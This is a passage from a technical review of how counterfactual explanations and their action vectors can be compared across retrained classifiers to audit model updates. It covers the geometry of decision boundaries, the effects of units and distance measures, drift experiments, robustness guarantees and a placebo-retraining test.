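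Artelt and colleagues extend their result beyond linear models by noting that a linear model can approximate any model locally. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) make this more precise for smooth boundaries in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, which studies how someone could copy a model by asking for counterfactuals. They prove that the line from x to its closest counterfactual always meets the boundary at a right angle. A ball growing around x first touches the boundary at the closest counterfactual. The ball and the boundary share a tangent plane there, and the ball's radius to that point is perpendicular to that plane.

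For curved boundaries, the cosine between two action vectors measures the angle between two tangent planes, one on each boundary, at points that may be some distance apart. It doesn't measure how far the boundary as a whole has rotated, because curvature alone can change the cosine.

Suppose a monitoring system treats readings within 10 units of a central point as normal and flags everything else. The centre is at (0, 0), so the smallest change that brings a reading at (3, 0) to the boundary is (7, 0). Retraining moves the centre to (0, −4) and keeps the radius the same. The reading is now 5 units from the centre and still normal, but the smallest change that brings it to the boundary is (3, 4). The cosine between the two changes is 0.6, even though the circle only moved. If a flat boundary had moved without rotating, the cosine would have been 1, provided that the reading's label stayed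 the same.

The lengths of action vectors are also harder to interpret. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) describes two inputs near a curved boundary whose decisions are equally robust to natural variation, even though one input is much farther from its closest counterfactual. So a longer action vector after an update does not necessarily mean that ordinary variation in the data is less likely to flip the decision. According to the paper, this problem does not arise with linear classifiers.

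Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Dissanayake and Dutta explain that these networks are linear within each of many regions. Their boundaries therefore consist of flat pieces. If the closest counterfactuals under h and h′ both fall inside flat pieces, the cosine gives the exact angle between those pieces. If one falls on a corner, the right-angle result no longer applies, and the direction depends partly on where x is. Decision trees have the same problem because their boundaries are made of steps.

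A few vectors also describe only a small part of a curved boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta consider a smooth boundary around a convex region of accepted inputs (a region without dents) and reconstruct it from the tangent planes at n counterfactuals. The expected error shrinks at the rate n^(−2/(d−1)), where d is the number of features. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many counterfactuals with three features and about 1,000 times as many with 21. Their analysis uses evenly spread inputs. An auditor cares mostly about regions where real cases occur, so her task may be easier, but eight group vectors can hardly show that a boundary in 21 dimensions has not moved.

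### The effect of units and of the distance being minimised

The theorems assume that one unit of every feature is equally large, so changing a feature's units changes the scores. Suppose the lender records savings in thousands of pounds instead of tens of thousands, which multiplies the second feature by ten. The rotated boundary becomes 0.8x₁ + 0.06x₂ = 5. It accepts the same people as before, but the cosine between its weight vector and (1, 0) is about 0.997 instead of 0.80. Saving another £10,000 now counts as a change of ten units, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary is almost entirely in income. The new action vector is about (1.99, 0.15), and its Euclidean distance from (3, 0) falls from 1.97 to 1.02.

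The result is different if the auditor finds the action vectors before converting the units. The vector (1.28, 0.96) becomes (1.28, 9.6), and its cosine with (3, 0) drops to 0.13. The same update could therefore look like almost no change in one audit and like an almost complete replacement of one feature by another in a different audit.

In an example from Wachter and colleagues, changing the distance measure changed the counterfactual even though the model stayed the same. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grade-point average, their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race. They then searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average predicted grade. For one student with a grade-point average of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39, minimising ordinary squared distance changed these to 1.5 and 38.4. When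 they divided each feature's squared difference by that feature's standard deviation, the result was 3.0 and 34.0 instead. The student's race stayed the same in both cases.

In the original units, the two action vectors are (−1.6, −0.6) and (−0.1, −5.0), and their cosine is about 0.37. An auditor who changed the normalisation between the two halves of a comparison could therefore report a large change in a model that nobody had updated. This could happen by accident if a bank recalculates its standard deviations from new data whenever it retrains. She can avoid this by fixing the scale on one reference dataset and using it for both searches and the comparison.

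The cosine theorem also assumes that the search minimises Euclidean distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend a scaled Manhattan distance, which divides each feature's absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, and adds up the results. Manhattan distance tends to produce explanations that change only a few features, which are easier for people to use. For a linear model, the smallest change by this measure normally affects only the feature with the largest weight. If the boundary starts at right angles to the income axis and turns by 44 degrees towards savings, income still has the larger weight, so the action vector changes only income and the cosine is 1. At 46 degrees, savings have the larger weight, so the action vector changes only savings and the cosine drops to 0.

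With Manhattan distance, a substantial rotation can therefore go unnoticed, and a rotation of only two degrees can produce perpendicular vectors. In their robustness paper, Artelt and colleagues warn of a similar jump between inputs, where two nearly identical people receive explanations involving entirely different features. The theorem also doesn't cover searches that favour plausibility, such as FACE, because they often don't return the closest counterfactual.

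Repeating an analysis with several distances shows whether a finding depends on the choice of distance. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which tests counterfactuals that language models write about their own decisions, does this for Llama 3.3 70B. It uses Manhattan distance scaled by median absolute deviation, a distance scaled by standard deviation, and one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original input and its counterfactual. This cosine measures similarity between inputs, so it is not comparable with the cosine between two action vectors.

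### Group averages

If a linear model gives every member of a group the same label, their action vectors are parallel, so averaging them does not change the direction. With a curved or bent boundary, averaging can hide a change completely.

Suppose every member of a group had the action vector (1, 0) under the old model, meaning one more unit of income and no change in loan length. Under the new model, everyone still needs more income, but half also need a longer loan, giving (0.8, 0.6), and half need a shorter one, giving (0.8, −0.6). A merging step like the one in Stępka and Stefanowski's algorithm would return the group's average vector, (0.8, 0). This average has a cosine of 1 with (1, 0), although each member's new vector has a cosine of 0.8 with it.

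The Euclidean distance between the group vectors is only 0.2, whereas each member's own distance is about 0.63. Each new vector has length 1 but their average has length 0.8, which is possible only if the members' directions differ. If the two halves had needed (0, 1) and (0, −1), the average would have been zero and the cosine undefined.

To detect such a split, the auditor should calculate a cosine for each member and report the spread as well as the average. But in this example every member's cosine is 0.8, so the scores show that something changed without showing that the group divided. The auditor can find the division by comparing the new vectors with one another, since the cosine between (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) is only 0.28.

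### Which score to report

Stępka and Stefanowski report both the directional and the Euclidean change for each pair of groups. Also reporting the lengths of the two vectors would make those figures easier to interpret, since an auditor can calculate the distance from the lengths and the cosine but cannot calculate the cosine from the distance alone. Each kind of change has a measurement that suits it, but none of these measurements shows whether the developer wanted the change.

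| Change | Cosine | Euclidean distance | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat boundary shifts without turning | stays at 1 | equals the size of the shift | the old and new lengths |
| A flat boundary turns | falls | depends on where the input is | the cosine, for inputs whose label is unchanged |
| A new feature gains a small weight | stays close to 1 | may be small | the signed change in that feature |
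| A group's members start to need different changes | may stay at 1 for the average | may be small for the average | each member's cosine, and the cosines between members |
| The model reverses every decision | stays at 1 | stays at 0 | prediction disagreement |

If there is room for only two numbers per group, the cosine and the ratio of the new length to the old are a good choice. In the lending example, they are 1 and 1.67 for the stricter income rule and 0.8 and 0.53 for the rule that also counts savings, so the two updates no longer look alike.

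## Experiments in which the change was known in advance

A comparison of action vectors is easiest to check when researchers have changed the data themselves and know what the retrained model should do differently. Stępka and Stefanowski built three such cases from simulated data, and Artelt and colleagues ran similar tests on simulated and real datasets. In most of them, the vectors changed in the features or groups the researchers expected. In one case the vectors changed although the predictions did not, but the search for counterfactuals, rather than a change in the model, may have caused this.

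### Three simulated kinds of drift

Stępka and Stefanowski generated inputs with two features, x₁ and x₂, from several Gaussian distributions. Each distribution produced a compact cluster of points, and each class contained more than one cluster. They then altered the clusters, retrained the model and compared the groups and action vectors from before and after.

| Change to the data | Prediction disagreement | Action vectors |
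|---|---|---|
| One cluster vanishes | about 0 | change moderately in the remaining groups |
| Two clusters swap labels | about 0.5 overall, 1.0 near both clusters | invert in every group |
| Clusters move and the boundary changes | 0.1 overall, 0.318 near one group | change direction in that group |

In the first case, a cluster belonging to class 1 vanished. The average x₂ of class 1 fell from 0.5 to 0.1, while class 0's averages didn't change. Stępka and Stefanowski compared the old and retrained models on the data from before and after the drift, including the lost cluster, and found that their outputs were almost the same. The group for the lost cluster had no match after the drift, and the remaining groups' vectors changed in both Euclidean distance and direction. Stępka and Stefanowski conclude that the model's counterfactual logic shifted in a way that neither the averages nor the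 predictions revealed.

In the second case, the inputs stayed the same, but two clusters exchanged labels. The centre of class 0 moved from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.5), and the centre of class 1 moved from (0.5, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.5). These figures fit four equal clusters near the corners of a square, with class 0 occupying the bottom two before the change and the right two after it. Half of all decisions therefore changed, including every decision near the two relabelled clusters.

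Stępka and Stefanowski report that the vectors of all groups inverted, with a change of direction close to the maximum. This is a larger change than we would expect from the corner layout. If a straight boundary turns from horizontal to vertical, the shortest change for each group turns from vertical to horizontal, so the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0, not the −1 of a full inversion. The clusters may have had a different layout, or "inverted" may partly mean that the two features exchanged roles.

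This drift would be noticeable without counterfactuals, since the old model would be wrong about half of the new labels. Stępka and Stefanowski consider the vectors and centroids useful because they show that labels changed and clusters did not move, which the class averages alone cannot establish. But it is simpler to look at the inputs without their labels. If the classes are equally large, the average input is (0.5, 0.5) both before and after the drift, and comparing the full distributions would confirm that only the labels had changed.

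The third case combined both kinds of change. One cluster of class 1 disappeared, and the class's average x₁ fell from 0.5 to 0.2. A cluster of class 0 moved, which raised that class's average x₂ from 0.3 to 0.4. Predictions changed only near the moved cluster, and the action vector of its group changed direction significantly. The paper's text later lists this group as stable, but its figure shows that the group shifted, so the text probably names it by mistake in place of the other class 0 group.

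Local disagreement and the action vectors both pointed to the right group here, while an overall disagreement of 0.1 would not have located it. However, the inputs in this group had also moved, so their counterfactuals would have started from a different place even if the model had not changed. The action vectors are therefore weaker evidence that the boundary moved than local disagreement is, because local disagreement compares both models on the same inputs.

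### Two explanations for the vanished cluster

The first case matters most for auditing because the predictions showed no change. Stępka and Stefanowski's explanation for the changed vectors is that retraining altered how the model's decisions depend on the features. The other possible explanation is that losing the cluster altered the counterfactual search and the grouping, regardless of any change in the model.

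The second explanation follows from how FACE works. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) links data points that lie close together and gives links through sparse regions a higher weight. It then lists as candidates the data points that lie in dense enough regions and that the model assigns to the desired class with enough confidence. The counterfactual is the candidate connected to the original input by the chain of links with the lowest total weight. It is therefore always an existing data point, and removing data points can force the search to choose another.

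If the two clusters of class 1 were equal in size, the reported averages put the lost one near (0.2, 0.9) and the surviving one near (0.1, 0.1). For an input of class 0 at (0.7, 0.8), the counterfactual before the drift would probably lie in the upper cluster, giving an action vector of roughly (−0.5, 0.1). After the drift, only the lower cluster remains, so the vector becomes roughly (−0.6, −0.7). The cosine between the two vectors is about 0.49, even if nobody has retrained the model. FACE would usually stop at the near edge of a cluster rather than its centre, so the real vectors would be shorter, but their direction would still change.

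The grouping may then change too, because class 0 inputs that used to have two destinations now share one. Their vectors become more alike, so the algorithm is less likely to put them in separate groups.

Retraining without the lost cluster may well also have moved the boundary, since a boundary can shift a long way through regions with no data without changing the label of any data point. But FACE could hardly have detected such a shift. When the data points are the same, the model affects FACE's search only by determining which points have the desired class with enough confidence. FACE will therefore return nearly the same counterfactuals for two models whose outputs are nearly identical on every point.

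The altered-logic explanation could still be right if Stępka and Stefanowski calculated disagreement from labels rather than probabilities. The models' confidence could then have changed without affecting the disagreement, and some data points might have crossed FACE's confidence threshold. Otherwise, the search and the regrouping seem the more likely cause.

Four runs of the same procedure would separate the two explanations.

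| Model | Data used for the search and grouping | What a difference from the first run would show |
|---|---|---|
| h | before the drift | (starting point) |
| h | after the drift | an effect of the data, since the model is the same |
| h′ | before the drift | an effect of retraining, since the data are the same |
| h′ | after the drift | both effects together |

Stępka and Stefanowski compare only the first run with the last. If the vectors changed just as much in the second run, the altered-logic explanation would be unnecessary. If they changed in the third run but not in the second, retraining would be the cause. Keeping each group's members the same in the first and third runs would also rule out regrouping. Because there are only two features, the researchers could also check the boundary directly by running both models on a fine grid of points that covers the empty regions.

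*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) uses a control of this kind for Isolation Forests, which flag unusual inputs. It trains one forest on an initial period and applies it unchanged to every later period. It also trains a new forest on each of four later periods, with the same settings and preprocessing. Any change in the unchanged forest's explanations must come from the data, so comparing them with the retrained forests' explanations isolates the effect of retraining.

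The source of the counterfactuals can matter even without drift. Kavouras and colleagues ran T-GLANCE on the Adult Income data with eight actions and several ways of generating candidate actions. The actions flipped about 99.9% of the unfavourable decisions whether the candidates came from DiCE or from nearest neighbours in the data, but their average cost was 1.8 with DiCE and 9.4 with nearest neighbours. Although cost does not measure direction, the fivefold difference suggests that the actions were quite different.

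### Blobs, house prices, walking and coffee

Artelt and colleagues compare individual counterfactuals, so regrouping cannot affect their results. Their clearest test uses data with two features, in which each class is a Gaussian blob. In the first batch, a threshold on the first feature separates the classes. In the second batch, separating them also requires the second feature.

They fitted a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, which models each feature within each class as a bell curve, to the first batch and then adapted it to the second. They generated 200 probe points between the two blobs and computed a counterfactual for each under both models. The two models' counterfactuals differed clearly in the second feature, as expected from the design.

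Artelt and colleagues computed counterfactuals for all 200 probe points, including any whose label had changed. These points lie where the models are most likely to disagree, so some of the measured difference may reflect changed decisions, which comparing the models' outputs would also have found. Reporting the points with unchanged labels separately would show how much of the difference comes from changed decisions.

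The test on house prices uses the Boston Housing data, which describe 506 cases by 13 features. The first batch contains the cases whose NOX value, a measure of air pollution, is at most 0.5. Artelt and colleagues fitted a linear regression to this batch and then refitted it to all the data. A regression predicts a number and has no decision boundary, so they searched for feature changes that would bring the predicted price to 20, give or take 5. The two models' counterfactuals differed almost only in NOX.

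Artelt and colleagues find this sensible because they had split the data by NOX. The method is also much less likely to pick out the expected feature by chance from 13 features than from two. But the result could also come from the units. NOX values in this dataset are all below 1, while property-tax rates run into the hundreds. A linear model fitted to such numbers tends to give NOX a large weight, so a search for the smallest change alters mainly NOX, however the data are split. Artelt and colleagues mention standardising the coffee data but not the housing data. They could test this explanation by splitting the data by another feature, such as the number of rooms, and checking whether the difference then appears in that feature.

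The human activity recognition experiment used smartphone recordings from 30 volunteers. The inputs were the median readings for each accelerometer and gyroscope axis over stretches of 64 readings. A naive Bayes classifier had to distinguish walking on level ground from walking upstairs in the first batch, and from walking downstairs in the second. After the classifier was adapted to the second batch, the counterfactuals changed noticeably in the accelerometer's Y axis and the gyroscope's X axis, along with some noise.

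Artelt and colleagues call both changes plausible, since going down instead of up should affect the accelerometer's Y axis, but they acknowledge that they do not know the right answer. They knew which activity they had replaced, but not how the replacement should affect a classifier's use of six sensor readings. They also explained why the two axes make sense only after seeing the result, which is less convincing than predicting them beforehand.

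The coffee test uses measurements of how strongly Arabica, Robusta and immature Arabica beans reflect light at 288 wavelengths. The researchers kept about one in five of these wavelengths. They trained one logistic regression on measurements from 26 June 2020 and another on those from 14 August, then repeated the comparison with data from 28 August. Each later model was trained from scratch rather than adapted from the first. Earlier analysis had shown that the data drifted between these dates but had not identified which wavelengths mattered.

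Artelt and colleagues took June samples that the June model classified correctly and the later model misclassified, and looked for changes that would make the later model classify them correctly. The average change was concentrated in a few wavelengths. That could help someone repair the later model, but the test does not compare two explanations of the same decision, and it does not cover samples on which both models agree, which are the cases that motivated the method. Neighbouring wavelengths also tend to carry similar information, so a model from another training run might have relied on slightly different ones.

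### Selecting the most relevant samples

Artelt and colleagues also tested whether their interest function could find the inputs that best illustrate a change. They ranked the test samples by the angle between the two models' gradients and plotted the counterfactual changes for only the highest-ranked samples.

For the blobs, they kept 10 of the 200 points, and the change in the second feature was still visible, with less noise. For the activity data, they kept 500 samples, about a third of the test set, and looked at changes that would turn walking on stairs into walking on level ground. The same sensor axes stood out with much less noise, and a small change in the gyroscope's Y axis became easier to see. They conclude that the ranking finds relevant samples and could save a person from inspecting every sample.

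The reduction in noise is weak evidence for this conclusion. A plot of 10 points usually shows less scatter than a plot of 200, so a fair test would compare the selected points with random sets of 10. The selection also favours large differences by design. The reasoning isn't completely circular, because the ranking uses gradients while the plots show full counterfactuals, but gradients and counterfactuals are closely related for smooth models such as these.

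The selected samples pointed to the same features as the full set, which is more encouraging. If the ranking had mostly found inputs with unstable explanations, we would expect their changes to vary widely in direction.

### Missing controls

The blobs test and the second and third drift cases support the limited claim that, after a large, known change to a model, the counterfactuals can change in the feature or group the researchers expect. The house-price test also supports this claim if the units do not explain its result. A method that failed these tests would be of little use, so passing them counts in its favor. But the results do not show how far an auditor can trust a difference when she does not know its cause.

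Neither paper reports results over repeated random seeds. Repeated runs matter for Stępka and Stefanowski because their groups depended on the seed before they switched to FACE, but they do not report how much the vectors in each of the three cases vary across new samples of points. They also do not name their classifier or give the number of inputs.

Both papers also lack a false-alarm rate, which is how often the method reports a change when there is none. Every test in the two papers involves a real change to the data, so a score that rose after any retraining would have detected all of them. Measuring false alarms would require placebo retraining, with no real change to the data, ideally from several starting models, as in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, which uses five base networks for each of its four datasets.

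The comparison with simpler tests is incomplete. Stępka and Stefanowski compare the action vectors with class averages and prediction disagreement. Each misses something that the groups show, but neither is a strong baseline. In the first case, clustering the inputs would have revealed the lost cluster without any counterfactuals.

Artelt and colleagues do not compare their results with a simpler method, although their models would make this easy. For house prices, they could have listed the 13 weights of the old regression next to the 13 new ones. The coffee models also have weights that can be compared directly, and the naive Bayes classifiers have a mean and a variance for every feature in each class. Comparing these values would have shown, independently of the counterfactuals, what changed in the model and not just in the data. They could then have checked whether larger changes in the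 models led to larger changes in the counterfactuals, and whether the counterfactuals missed any model changes.

### Later work on drifting data

Kostrzewa and colleagues, including Stefanowski, returned to drift in 2026 but did not repeat the three cases. They cite the earlier study only as explaining a single drift event. Their experiments, each run five times, still show why repeated runs matter. They trained a classifier on 1,000 simulated inputs, computed counterfactuals with RobX, a method designed to withstand model changes, and then updated the classifier on 2,000 more inputs as the data drifted.

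On the Rotating Hyperplane stream with logistic regression, an average of 29% of the original counterfactuals still worked at the end, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With a decision tree that adapts to new data, the average was 35%, but the standard deviation was 34 points. Someone who ran the tree experiment once could have concluded that almost no counterfactuals survive this drift or that most of them do. The percentages exclude inputs that the updated model already assigned to the desired class.

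The results also depended on the kind of drift. The data also drifted in SEA, another standard artificial stream, but at least 99% of the original counterfactuals still worked at the end with either classifier. Checking old counterfactuals would therefore have missed a change that the researchers had put into the data. Kostrzewa and colleagues suggest that RobX's explanations were robust enough for this milder drift. That robustness is good for an applicant who has received advice, but it makes the explanations less sensitive to the changes an auditor is looking for.

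As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the three drift cases or a test of changing group counterfactuals on a real data stream. Artelt and colleagues used real activity and coffee data, but they divided it into separate batches and did not follow a model through a series of updates. Stępka and Stefanowski leave real streams to future work and expect overlapping classes, noise and outliers to make them harder. Kostrzewa and colleagues also leave real streams and group counterfactuals to future work. Their simulations use only a few features, all numerical, whereas a lender's records also contain categories such as occupation, and the length of an action vector then depends on how those categories are encoded.

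## How far counterfactuals move under retraining with no intended change

Retraining usually changes a model's counterfactuals somewhat, even when nobody intends to change its decisions. If an auditor finds a cosine of 0.8 between the old and new action vectors after an update, she needs to know what cosine routine retraining would have produced. Researchers have measured how often old counterfactuals stop producing the desired decision after such retraining, but they have published much less about how far the action vectors change direction.

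### A new random seed or one missing data point

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, tested two very small changes to how deep networks are trained. They trained a base network on each of six datasets and computed counterfactuals for it. They then trained 100 more networks from different random starting parameters, and another 100 from the same starting parameters, leaving out one random data point each time. The invalidation rate is the average share of these networks that give a counterfactual a different label from the base network. The table shows the rates for counterfactuals found by minimising Euclidean distance.

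| Dataset | One data point removed | New random seed |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 36% | 56% |
| Taiwanese credit default | 27% | 72% |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 55% | 61% |
| Seizure detection | 64% | 77% |
| Cardiotocography (fetal heart monitoring) | 48% | 49% |
| Warfarin dosing | 35% | 30% |

Invalidation rates varied widely with the search method. With one data point removed, a search borrowed from research on adversarial examples had a rate of 94% on the seizure data but only 4% on cardiotocography. A method that looks for counterfactuals resembling real data did better, with rates of at most 20% after removing a point and 35% after changing the seed.

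These rates do not show that the boundary moved far. The closest counterfactual lies almost exactly on the boundary, so if retraining is equally likely to move the boundary either way, about half of the retrained networks will no longer assign it to the desired class, however small the movement. This would explain rates near 50% but not a rate of 94%, which may have occurred because the search found small regions that only the base network assigned to the desired class.

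### Why distance is a poor guide to stability

With a linear model, a counterfactual farther from the original input is also farther past the boundary, so it is more likely to remain valid after retraining. Black and colleagues prove that this can fail even in a network with one hidden layer, because moving away from one part of the boundary can bring the counterfactual closer to another. In their experiments, the distance between an input and its counterfactual explained between 1% and 17% of the variation in invalidation rates, depending on the dataset.

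They propose two better indicators, the model's confidence at the counterfactual and its Lipschitz constant nearby. A function has Lipschitz constant K in a region if its outputs for any two inputs there differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs. Suppose a model accepts applicants who score at least 0.5, and a counterfactual scores 0.9, so the score must fall by 0.4 before the decision changes. If K is 0.2, the boundary is at least 2 units away. If K is 4, it could be only 0.1 units away. Unlike the distance from the original input, confidence and K together set a minimum distance between the counterfactual and the boundary.

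Black and colleagues turned this into a method, Stable Neighbor Search. It starts from an existing counterfactual and searches nearby for a point with a high average score along the straight line from the zero vector to that point. Its counterfactuals had invalidation rates of at most 4% after retraining with one data point removed and 16% after retraining with a different seed. On German Credit, one version moved inputs by 3.4 units on average and had a 7% invalidation rate with new seeds, compared with 7.15 units and 35% for the method that searches for realistic counterfactuals.

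This comparison shows that distance alone does not determine stability, but the evidence for the Lipschitz constant's role is less direct. Black and colleagues did not report how well the constant predicts invalidation, and their final search maximises an average score instead of minimising the constant.

Their theorem also assumes that fine-tuning changes only the network's top layer. It bounds the change in the model's average gradient along that line. The bound is K times a sum that includes a fixed positive term, so it stays above zero even if fine-tuning changes nothing. A small K is also weak evidence that the gradient kept its direction, because a small K makes the gradients short. For example, the gradients (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) differ by only 0.014 but are perpendicular.

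### Eight kinds of model change

*Robust to Which Model Change?*, a broader and more recent comparison, builds 25 variants of each base network in each of eight families, for a total of 1,000 changed models per dataset. It tests the same counterfactuals on all of them. The table shows how often the variants' decisions on test inputs differed from the base network's, averaged over the four datasets.

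| Family | What changes | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | the training data, resampled with replacement | 4.92% |
| Architecture | the network's width and depth | 4.69% |
| New initialisation | the random starting parameters | 4.57% |
| Label update | 1%, 5% or 10% of training labels, flipped at random | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | the optimiser, learning rate and weight decay | 3.10% |
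| Data addition | 25% to 100% of a reserved pool, added to the training data | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, removed | 1.87% |
| Parameter perturbation | small random changes to the parameters | 0.95% |

Counterfactuals changed far more often than test decisions. Across all eight families, only 52% to 68% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method remained valid, depending on the dataset. Most test inputs are some distance from the boundary, whereas Wachter's method looks for points close to it. On the Breast Cancer data, 96% of these counterfactuals remained valid after small parameter perturbations, but only 50% did after a new initialisation.

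APΔS, which tests counterfactuals against random parameter changes, had an even larger gap on the same data. About 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid after parameter perturbations, but only 11% did after a new initialisation. RobX moves counterfactuals towards training cases where the model's scores are high and steady, and at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals stayed valid in every family and dataset. However, they were farther from the original inputs. On HELOC, the average distance was 0.96 with RobX's less demanding setting and 0.44 with Wachter's method.

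An auditor should therefore be careful about using the share of old counterfactuals that still work as a measure of change, because the same set of retrained models could look very different from the base model when Wachter's method generates the counterfactuals and almost identical when RobX does. Prediction disagreement is also an incomplete measure, since *Robust to Which Model Change?* notes that two families of models with similar disagreement can invalidate different counterfactuals.

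Fine-tuning continues training from the base network, but none of the eight families does. Seven reuse the base network's random initialisation or perturb its trained parameters, and the eighth starts from a new initialisation. The disagreement figures show how much the type of retraining matters, but an auditor cannot infer from them what to expect from a fine-tuned model.

### Retraining only the final classifier

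Gemou and colleagues come closer to fine-tuning because they freeze the encoder and retrain only the linear classifier on top. In 22 of the 23 combinations of dataset and encoder in their full results, accuracy varied by at most 3 percentage points between retrained classifiers, but the share of inputs whose label the search could flip varied by a median of 20.5 points.

They also compared different encoders with similar accuracy. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, two encoders differed by 1 point in accuracy but 65 points in flip rate. For film reviews, BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, had the same accuracy to two decimal places but differed by 19 points in flip rate. These gaps are harder to interpret because the search used the same radius for both encoders, and the same distance can mean different things in different embedding spaces. Retraining on a frozen encoder avoids this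 problem.

The variation between retrained classifiers may partly come from stopping training early. A linear classifier trained with the usual loss and some regularisation has a single best solution, so every random start should lead to the same boundary if training runs long enough. Gemou and colleagues trained for at most 100 passes through the data (epochs), and ended sooner if validation accuracy stopped improving. Longer training might have removed much of the variation, although this would not work for a deep network, whose loss has many low points.

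Gemou and colleagues calculated the angle between each classifier and a maximum-margin classifier, and found that larger angles generally went with lower flip rates. They did not report the angles between the retrained classifiers, which would show how far a new random start turns the boundary. They could have measured this change in direction directly, because the cosine theorem applies to their linear classifiers when there are two classes.

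### What guarantees of validity cover

Some methods offer a formal guarantee that a counterfactual will keep its label after a model update. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) introduced BetaRCE, which takes a counterfactual from any search method and moves it until enough retrained models give it the desired label. The user first defines which kinds of retraining to allow, such as new seeds or resampled data. BetaRCE then guarantees, with confidence α, that a random model retrained in one of these ways will give the counterfactual the desired label with probability at least δ.

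BetaRCE estimates how likely a counterfactual is to stay valid after retraining by training k models and counting how many it is valid for. The main comparison used 32 models and a 95% confidence level. The counterfactual must be valid for all 32 to be certified at a probability of 0.9, because a single failure lowers the certified value to about 0.88. In tests with new seeds, 90% of the counterfactuals certified at 0.9 remained valid on both the Diabetes and HELOC datasets. With resampled HELOC data, 88% remained valid, slightly below the certified level.

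BetaRCE's guarantee applies only to the kinds of retraining that the user listed. If the user listed only retraining with different random seeds, the guarantee would not cover a later update that taught the model a new lending rule.

Stępka and colleagues also tested ordinary counterfactuals, including those from FACE, which favours plausible ones. After retraining with new seeds, about 72% of FACE's counterfactuals remained valid on each of the two datasets, compared with 92% and 82% for DiCE. When a retrained model rejects the data point that FACE chose, FACE has to pick another, possibly nearby, so the action vector changes too. FACE's results suggest that plausible counterfactuals are not necessarily stable under retraining.

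Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, give a different guarantee for probabilistically safe counterfactuals. Their models have a probability distribution over parameters instead of one fixed value for each. A counterfactual is δ-safe if its average predicted probability for the desired class is at least 1 − δ, so a smaller δ is stricter here. It is ε-robust if that probability has a variance of at most ε across the distribution. After an update, the average probability p′ satisfies

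p′ ≥ 1 − δ − 2√(D/2),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution over parameters has moved.

With δ = 0.05, the probability is guaranteed to stay above one half only if D is below about 0.10, and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero once D reaches about 0.45. In an example with the Breast Cancer data, Duell and Fan added 1% of the training data at a time and updated only the final layer, with a very low learning rate. D stayed below 0.0005, and the guaranteed minimum was about 0.97. They acknowledge that the bound is useful only for small updates. It is also looser than necessary, because quantities between 0 and 1 don't need the factor of 2. Without that factor, the probability would be guaranteed to stay above one half for D up to about 0.40.

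Both guarantees cover the label or predicted probability of one point, not the direction of the boundary. In the earlier lending example, the old counterfactual stayed valid when the boundary turned 37 degrees but became invalid when the boundary shifted without turning. An auditor therefore cannot use a validity guarantee to decide what cosine is normal, and has to measure it on retrained versions of her own model.

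### Noise from the model, the search and the grouping

A low cosine similarity after routine retraining can come from the model, the counterfactual search or the way inputs are grouped. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023) distinguish changes to the model from changes to the explanation method's settings. They note that changing how a search weights its competing goals can change the explanations dramatically.

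When a search tests randomly sampled candidates, changing its seed can change the counterfactual it returns for the same model and input. The search may also explain the changed vectors in the vanished-cluster case. Fixing the seed makes a search repeatable, but after a slight change to the model, the same starting point can still lead to a quite different counterfactual.

An auditor can measure search noise by running the search on h with several seeds while keeping the groups fixed. To measure grouping noise, she can keep the individual counterfactuals and repeat the grouping on random subsets of the inputs. To measure the effect of the model's seed, she can retrain with several seeds while keeping the groups and search settings fixed.

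Suppose a group's action vectors from two searches on the same model have an average cosine similarity of 0.95, while those from searches on h and a retrained model have an average of 0.92. If the sources of noise are independent and the angles are small, their contributions to 1 − cos roughly add. The search then accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.08, and retraining for about 0.03. Averaging the vectors from several searches on each model would reduce the search noise and make the effect of retraining easier to see.

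### A placebo test

An auditor can allow for all three kinds of noise by comparing the real update with placebo retraining. Suppose a lender fine-tunes a model h to accept more people with short credit histories, using examples with revised labels. For each placebo, the lender fine-tunes h again on the same applications with their original labels and a different random seed, keeping the number of training steps, the learning rate and everything else the same. The auditor then applies the same search and grouping procedure to every model and calculates the cosine between each group's action vector under that model and its action vector under h.

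The numbers here are invented to illustrate the test. With 19 placebos, the cosines for one group range from 0.86 to 0.97, while the real update gives 0.81. If the revised labels had made no difference, all 20 cosines would have come from the same process, and each would have been equally likely to be the lowest. The probability that the real update has the lowest cosine by chance is therefore 1/20, so p = 0.05. In general,

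p = (1 + number of placebo cosines at or below the real one) / (1 + number of placebos).

If two placebos had been lower than the real update, p would have been 3/20, or 0.15. With 19 placebos, the real update has to be lower than all of them to reach the 5% level. With 99, up to four placebos can be lower.

Testing several groups makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent groups tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the overall level by the number of tests, so a group is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.005, or 1/200. The auditor needs at least 199 placebos to get a p-value that low, and she can use the same 199 for all ten groups.

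She can avoid correcting for ten comparisons by taking the lowest cosine across the ten groups in each model and comparing only that. If the real update's lowest cosine is below that of all 19 placebos, p is again 1/20. However, a group whose vector always varies widely would usually have the lowest cosine and could hide a change in a steadier group. To reduce this problem, she can divide each group's 1 − cos by its average over all 20 models and compare the highest result from each model.

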